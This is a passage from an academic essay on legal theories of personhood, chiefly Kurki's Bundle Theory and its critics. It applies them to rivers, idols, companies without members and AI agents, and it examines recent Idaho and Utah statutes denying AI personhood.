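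Fasel uses their work to construct what he calls the Fundamental Rights View, on which to be a legal person is to hold fundamental legal rights. These are complex sets of protections for the holder's basic interests. Competing interests cannot easily override them, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. All living human beings who have been born have such rights. Animals and foetuses generally do not, and slaves did not. Companies have at least one, the right to property. The view allows children and adults to have different rights. It therefore matches the extensional beliefs that Kurki uses to test definitions, without relying on a list of incidents.

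Kurki admits that his theory is the more complicated one, but he argued in his 2019 book that a simpler explanation is better only if other things are equal. He repeated in 2023 that a theory should not sacrifice explanatory power for simplicity. This is a good answer to the Orthodox View, which is wrong about animals and slaves, but it does not answer Fasel, who claims to explain the same beliefs equally well. Kurki's 2023 book moves somewhat closer to Fasel's position. Kurki now says that animals have only "simple" rights, as opposed to fundamental ones, a distinction he takes from the legal scholar Saskia Stucki.

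A better defence is that Fasel's view is less simple than it sounds. His definition of a fundamental right already combines protection, interests and standing, which are separate incidents in Kurki's bundle. It is also unclear how many fundamental rights personhood requires. If the right to property is enough for a company, it should be enough for Solveig. Fasel also deliberately leaves duties aside. That matters little in a debate about animals, but much of the argument about AI personhood concerns liability, which a theory of fundamental rights does little to address. Kurki's extra complexity is therefore easier to justify for AI than for animals.

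### One kind of personhood or several?

Fasel also objects that Kurki recognises only one bundle, when different fields of law may have different kinds of personhood that overlap without sharing any essential feature. Fasel therefore wants a less unified account than Kurki's, while Hermansson wants one with a firmer core.

Fasel has some support from the courts. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a citizens' initiative to give primates fundamental rights. It held that the Civil Code's definition of a person does not apply throughout Swiss law and so does not prevent public law from giving rights to primates. In 2013 an Oregon court held that a horse counted as a "person" under a rule that lets police enter property in an emergency.

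Kurki replies with the distinction between legal persons and legal subjects, which was already in the book that Fasel reviewed. An entity can have a status in one field of law without being a legal person overall. Kurki applies this to Tommy, a chimpanzee for whom campaigners sought habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention. If they had won, Tommy would have become a subject of habeas corpus, but calling him a legal person without qualification would have been misleading, because he would still have lacked most of what human beings and companies have.

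Fasel answers that lawyers in civil-law countries mostly use "legal subject" and "legal person" as synonyms, as Wojtczak does, and that campaigners and courts already speak of a "person for the purposes of habeas corpus" without confusion. The dispute here is largely about words, since both descriptions give Tommy the same rights. Kurki's distinction does have the advantage of keeping a name for the broad status that adults, infants and companies share, and it discourages people from assuming that one victory in court brings the rest of the bundle. But it does not show that the broad status is a single thing. Kurki supports that view by claiming that the incidents depend on one another in Western legal systems, and Fasel is right that this leaves open what their common function is.

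### An AI agent that someone owns

Suppose a statute lets an AI agent own property and make contracts in its own name, and lets its creditors sue it. A company owns the agent and may switch it off at any time. The agent orders €50,000 worth of parts but has only €20,000, and does not pay.

Kurki would probably not call this agent a legal person without qualification. It resembles the slave who trades with a *peculium*, because its owner can end the arrangement at will. This is not certain, since Kurki allows that something people can own may be a legal person in some circumstances. Much would depend on whether the owner could also take the agent's money. If so, the agent would be close to an extension of its owner. If the money stayed out of the owner's reach even after a shutdown, the agent would be in the grey area. Either way, it would be a legal subject in property and contract law.

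Under Fasel's pluralism, the answer could differ between private and public law. He suggests that the Orthodox View may be correct for private law, in which case the agent would be a person there because it has rights and duties. In public law, it would need fundamental rights to be a person. Its right to property might count as one, as a company's does, but it is unclear which of its basic interests the law protects if its owner may switch it off at will. Mocanu would probably call it a legal person for the purposes of trade, with partial legal capacity and a low position on the gradient.

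Whether the agent is called a person makes no difference to the supplier of the parts, which can sue the agent and collect the €20,000 either way. Whether the supplier can recover the other €30,000 from the owner depends on the rules about the owner's liability. Calling the agent a person also wouldn't stop the owner from switching it off, since a company is a legal person and its owners can normally wind it up.

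The label can matter when a rule uses the word "person" without defining it. In 2021 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office rejected an application that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Hermansson notes that the board did so because DABUS was not a "person with legal capacity". A court applying such a rule would still have to decide what "person" means in it, and on Fasel's account the meaning could differ between statutes.

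Whether an agent has full legal personhood or only partial legal capacity can also matter when no rule covers a case. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki's book never explains what lawyers need the concept of legal personhood for. One use is to set a default in such cases. Suppose someone leaves the agent money in a will, and the statute does not mention inheritance. A full legal person can presumably inherit unless there is a reason against it, while an agent with only partial legal capacity cannot inherit unless its function requires it to.

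## Can the law make anything a legal person, including an AI?

Scholars disagree about how freely a legislature can decide who or what is a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales wrote in 2021 that AI can "unequivocally" be a legal person, because a head of state, a legislature or a court only has to decide that some AI has that status. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. At the other extreme is the Only-Persons View, on which only beings that are already persons in a moral or metaphysical sense can be legal persons. Kurki defends a position in between, on which the candidates are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, and possibly AI systems.

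To show that there must be a limit, he asks whether a legislature could make a sip of coffee he took on 26 June 2022 into a legal person. It is hard to say what such a law would mean. But the example shows only that some limit exists, and a sip of coffee is much easier to rule out than a river or a computer program.

### What a declaration can achieve

Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, applies the argument to rivers and other parts of nature that cannot feel. He first answers the legal theorist Michael Hartney, who held that trees have rights if a statute says they do. Kurki replies that a judge may need to adopt a statute's assumptions to work out what it requires, but a theorist explaining the resulting law does not. Suppose a corrupt elite sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declares it a god and collects public money as its representatives. A court may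 have to reason as if the monster existed, but a theorist need not conclude that a monster owns property.

Kurki uses a comparison from Hans Kelsen to argue that a statute can apply the rules about persons to a river without making the river a person. Under a German commercial rule, someone who does not return goods in time has the same obligations as someone who accepted them, and nobody has to believe that the late recipient really accepted the goods. The statute about the river is still valid law, and Kurki disputes only how to describe it.

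Another argument for the Anything-Goes View is that if the law can make a legal person of a company, which nobody can touch, it can surely do the same with a river. Kurki answers that "company" has two meanings. It can mean a legal platform, which is the set of rights and duties itself. In that sense, asking what else could be a company makes as little sense as asking what could be a debt. It can also mean an organised group of people, which can have purposes and interests of its own. In that sense, companies show that groups can be legal persons, but not that a river can be one. This is a good answer for ordinary companies. A company with no members and an AI in charge is a harder case, because there is no group behind it.

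### Why nobody can wrong a river

Kurki's own test starts from claim-rights, since an infant's kind of personhood consists mainly of them. Someone who breaks a duty owed to the holder of a claim-right wrongs that holder. A guardian who mismanages an infant's money wrongs the infant, but someone who neglects a plant in their care does not wrong the plant, because nothing matters to a plant from its own point of view. Kurki adapts this idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who observes that petrol is good for a car but not from the car's point of view. He concludes that only sentient beings, and groups of them, can hold claim-rights. A looser test, under which anything that maintains itself has interests, would also include flames and hurricanes.

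In Kurki's theory, who can be a legal person also depends on who has ultimate value. Kurki thinks only sentient beings have it, but Joseph Raz, the philosopher who introduced the term, did not think dogs do. The disagreement about legal personhood is therefore partly ethical, as Kurki acknowledges.

A river also fails the test for active personhood, which requires agency, because it cannot foresee or intend a flood. One writer imagined a contract that promises a river goats if it rises, but the usual rules about mistake or unforeseen events could not apply to it.

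Kurki thinks the legal personhood of New Zealand's Whanganui River is better understood as something like a foundation or a trust. The legal person may be a group of people whose shared interests the administrators represent, or there may be no beneficiary, only administrators with a purpose to carry out. He had treated idols similarly in 2019. He accepts that calling the river a person can be worthwhile as a symbol of respect for the Māori, who regard it as a spiritual being. He also accepts that anyone who shares this belief has reason to think the river really can be a legal person.

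The sentience test also has difficult cases among human beings, such as people in a permanent coma, whom the law treats as persons. Kurki calls such cases exceedingly difficult and leaves open the possibility that these people cannot hold rights. He ends the article by accepting that his whole theory may be mistaken, but insists that only argument could show this, not a decision by a legislature.

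### Should the limits be pragmatic instead?

Whether something is sentient does not depend on what any society decides. In *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*, Banaś (2021) argues that this should trouble legal positivists, who hold that law depends on social facts alone. He thinks that even Kurki's legal platforms, which look like pure creations of law, rest on features that are not social. He suggests that any limits on legal personhood are pragmatic rather than conceptual or metaphysical.

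Kurki replies to the positivist argument in the 2023 book. He cites Banaś in a note but doesn't discuss the point about platforms. He says that legislators can enact whatever the constitution allows, but scholars still have to explain what the legislators have enacted. Companies exist because of legal decisions, yet scholars can argue that a company is just the people in it. The 2022 article adds that many prominent positivists accept limits on who can hold rights. One of them, Matthew Kramer, thinks that cattle could hold rights in every legal system and rock formations in none. This shows that a positivist doesn't have to accept the Anything-Goes View, but not that Kurki's limits are better than pragmatic ones. Pragmatic limits could also exclude the sip of coffee, since making it a person would serve no purpose.

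Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, describes in more detail an alternative that treats legal personhood as an artefact, something a political community creates through its shared attitudes and uses for a purpose. That purpose might be to make trade easier, protect something or express the community's values. On this view, nothing in nature limits who can receive the status. Banaś also asks whether institutions with such different purposes are really one institution, which brings him close to Fasel's pluralism. By contrast, he classes Kurki as a Realist, someone who ties legal personhood to features that exist outside the law. He complains that Kurki never gives an exact condition for holding the status beyond being able to hold claim-rights and perform acts. That is fair to the 2019 book he cites, but the 2022 article names sentience as a condition for claim-rights.

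The 2025 article discusses AI only briefly, listing it among the new candidates for personhood and mentioning the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons. But if the limits are pragmatic, a legislature would not need to know whether an AI is conscious before making it a person. It would only need a good enough reason, which is also roughly the position of Leibo and colleagues. This approach is weak because the purpose of granting rights explains why a community would want an AI to have them, but not who is wronged when someone violates them. That gap is serious in a debate about protecting AI for its own sake, though it may not matter much in one about unpaid invoices.

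Siltala defends a similar position, which he calls conventionalism. He sees no obstacle to making a river, a rock or a sacred forest a legal person, as long as someone like a priest speaks for it. Kurki answers that if the priests believe the rock has a will, it makes sense for their community to treat it as a person. Someone who describes their duties may have to imagine that the rock has a will. But an outside analyst can still say that the rock is not the kind of thing the priests think it is.

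Siltala would also prefer lawyers to study the specific rights and duties the law gives an entity, rather than ask whether it is a person. Kurki partly agrees. In the 2023 book, he says that legal personhood is mostly a conclusion lawyers reach once they know an entity's legal situation. But some narrower categories work as what he calls "inference tickets". A lawyer who learns that something is a limited liability company can infer a good deal about its legal position, unless a special rule makes an exception. No such category exists for AI systems, and until a legislature creates one, a lawyer could infer much less from learning that an AI is a legal person.

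Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "capacity". When civil lawyers say that someone has the capacity for rights, they mean a legal status, which a legislature can confer. Philosophers may mean that a being is the kind of thing that can hold rights, which Kurki calls "conceptual capacity". He notes that Joshua Gellers, in the book *Rights for Robots*, uses the word in the philosophers' sense, although Gellers knows the distinction. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a robot has the capacity for rights because one means the kind of thing it is and the other means its legal status.

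Gellers also contrasts two ways of deciding how to treat a robot. On a properties-based approach, which Kurki accepts as a description of his own, the answer depends on what the robot is. On a relational approach, people acquire obligations to a robot through their social relations with it, whatever its internal properties. Under the relational approach, the AI ancestor that Leibo and colleagues imagine could have a claim on its family even if it feels nothing.

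### Whose beliefs, and which persons?

Kurki tests definitions of legal personhood against a list of shared beliefs, on which human beings who are born, alive and sentient are legal persons unless they are slaves. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, argue that this list is less neutral than he claims. They see no reason why a theory must respect a grossly immoral belief, such as the belief that slaves are not persons, just because many people once held it. They also think that value judgments are needed to show that some right-holders are not legal persons, a finding central to Kurki's case against the Orthodox View.

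Kurki could answer that recording how slave societies classified people does not endorse it. A theory that counted slaves as legal persons would hide part of what the law did to them. That seems right about history, but it does not make the whole list neutral. For example, the word "sentient" excludes people in a permanent coma from the clear cases, and they are the human beings who pose the greatest difficulty for his later argument about claim-rights. The list also cannot resolve whether an AI could be a legal person, because there is no settled belief about AI to put on it. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu add that their criticisms leave Kurki's analysis of the incidents intact. A lawyer could therefore use his table of incidents to study an AI's legal position without accepting his argument against the Orthodox View.

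In the same symposium, Naffine (2021), in *Hidden presuppositions and the problem of paradigm persons*, finds the book orthodox in one important respect, which is that its analysis of the person tends to assume a male subject. Her objection is not about AI, but the choice of model also matters for AI. Kurki models the incidents on what infants and independent adults have in Western legal systems. Judging an AI by this list means asking how closely its legal position resembles a human being's, which could miss protections or duties that only an AI would need, such as a rule about copying it.

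### The idol and the AI

Kurki denies that an idol can be a legal person, but he accepts Shawn Bayern's company without members, controlled by an AI, as a case of AI personhood, even if the AI has no ultimate value. His tests give the following results.

| Candidate | Can anyone wrong it? | Can it act? | Who is the legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Yes | No | The infant |
| River or idol | No | No | Its administrators or the people it benefits, if anyone |
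| Company with members | Yes, because sentient beings make up the group | Yes | The group |
| Company without members, run by an AI that feels nothing | No | Yes | The AI, according to Kurki |

The main difference between the idol and the AI is that the AI can act. The 2022 article applies the same distinction to an art project called terra0, which imagines a forest that sells licences to log its own trees through automated contracts and eventually buys itself. Kurki says that if there is an agent here, it is the algorithm or its programmers, and certainly not the forest. The idol is like the forest, while the AI in Bayern's company is like the algorithm. Kurki is therefore consistent about duties and competences, which depend on agency.

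Kurki is less convincing about claim-rights. When a customer fails to pay the AI's company, the 2022 article implies that the customer wrongs nobody who could hold the right to payment, since the AI has no stake in the outcome and the company has no members. Kurki's earlier answer was that the AI holds its rights as an administrator, as the board members of a foundation do. But board members are human beings, and people can wrong them by interfering with their work. The comparison assumes that an AI can be wronged in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

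Kurki's other reason for treating the two cases differently is that an idol has a human administrator who can hold the rights, while the AI's company has nobody but the AI to hold them. This shows only that it would be convenient for the AI to hold the rights, which doesn't establish that it can. In 2019, he also said that a malfunctioning AI keeps its claim-rights as long as the legal system recognises its contracts. That is hard to reconcile with his objection to Hartney that official recognition does not settle who holds a right.

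Kurki could say that such an AI is only an active legal person, with duties and competences but no claim-rights. The law would then treat the customer's debt as if someone held the matching right, much as it treats late goods as accepted. This would be consistent, but it would make the AI's personhood partly a fiction, like the river's. A sentient AI would not raise the problem, because people could wrong it. Kurki also does not rule out machine interests merely because humans chose the machine's goals. He doubts that the origin of a goal matters, and asks what we would say about a machine whose goals were set at random.

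### Statutes that deny personhood to AI

Legislators have also begun to decide what cannot be a legal person. Liebman (2026) studies two such American statutes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar list of things.

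Liebman, an animal law scholar who thanks Kurki for comments on a draft, considers the Bundle Theory the most compelling alternative to the Orthodox View. He argues that the statutes conflict with both theories. For instance, the sponsor of Utah's bill said that it identifies personhood with being human, "and that's it", although companies remain legal persons in Utah. Liebman concludes that legal personhood has no stable meaning and that people use the concept to carry on political and ethical disputes.

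A legislature can deny AI legal personhood without contradicting the Bundle Theory, which explains what legal persons have. But the statutes that do so fit the theory badly, because they treat personhood as a single thing that the state either grants or refuses. If personhood is a set of separable incidents, a ban on granting "personhood" leaves a lot of room to give AI some of those incidents.

Such a ban would clearly stop a court in Utah from declaring an AI a legal person. It would probably also stop an agency from giving an AI most of the bundle without calling it a person. But it would not obviously prevent a law against cruelty to robots, or a rule that gives legal effect to contracts an AI concludes, because each provides at most one or two incidents of legal personhood. On the Orthodox View, any right makes its holder a person, so the ban would forbid every right for an AI. It would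 also conflict with Idaho's law against cruelty to animals, which gives animals rights on the interest theory, whereas the Bundle Theory avoids this conflict.

But because the theory sets no exact threshold, a judge could not say how many incidents of personhood an AI may have before the state has broken the ban. A legislature that wants a clearer rule has to prohibit rights as well as personhood. Liebman describes a 2023 North Dakota bill that would have done this for AI by also banning "any right personhood entails", but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. A 2020 Florida law does stop local governments from granting any legal rights to animals, plants or bodies of water, but it does not cover AI.

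Bayern's company without members would be a difficult case under the Idaho statute. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, wants Idaho to repeal the ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. A court could avoid the conflict by saying that the company is the person and the AI runs it. That answer fails on Kurki's theory, because the company's name refers only to a platform, which the AI holds. The ban would then apply to an AI that nobody had declared to be a person.

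Kurki's objection to the Anything-Goes View also applies to these bans. If calling a river a person does not make it one, then denying that an AI is a person does not stop it from being one. Suppose Idaho gave an AI its own property, access to the courts and freedom from ownership, but kept its ban. A theorist who followed Kurki could still describe the AI as a legal person, but an Idaho court could not call it one or grant it any benefit that a statute reserves for "persons".
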